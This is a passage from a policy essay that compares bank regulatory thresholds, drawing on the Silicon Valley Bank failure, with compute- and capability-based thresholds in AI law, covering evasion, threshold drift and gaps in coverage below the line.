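Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, shows what can happen when a threshold misses a risky firm. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, leaving regulators some discretion above $100 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank would have faced its first official stress test in 2020 instead of 2024 under the earlier rules. It would also have had to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and in December 2022 it would have been about $8 billion short.

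The bank never reached $250 billion in assets, but it would have come under the full liquidity rule through a second trigger, $10 billion in foreign exposure, which it passed in 2020. This is good evidence for the EU's approach of letting a model enter the higher level by more than one route.

It is less clear that the old rules would have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve noted that the bank might have managed its size and foreign exposure to avoid them, and the ABA Banking Journal quotes the review's statement that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure". According to the law firm Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), the Fed's inspector general was more critical of the supervisory staff and mostly didn't blame the changed thresholds. The old rules would probably have exposed the shortage earlier, but someone would still have had to act on it.

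#### Where the bank comparison stops

Bank thresholds drift as well, since inflation and growth push more banks over a fixed dollar amount. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that the Fed may correct for this by adjusting its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. A five-year schedule would be far too slow for AI. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls about 240-fold in five years.

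Banks below a threshold are still supervised. Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* lists rules that tighten at $500 million in assets and again at $1 billion, and examiners visit much smaller banks too. California's frontier duties, however, don't apply at all to a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations, so failing to cover a risky model leaves a much larger gap in oversight. Adding light duties at lower levels of compute would make the AI rules more like the banking rules and give developers less reason to stop just below the threshold.

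Banking is the better guide to thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending, where the main problems are evasion, drift and how sharply obligations increase at the threshold. It offers little guidance on capability tests, because a bank's assets are an accounting total, while a capability has to be inferred from test results. For laws that rely on a hacking score or a capability index, the history of IQ is more useful.
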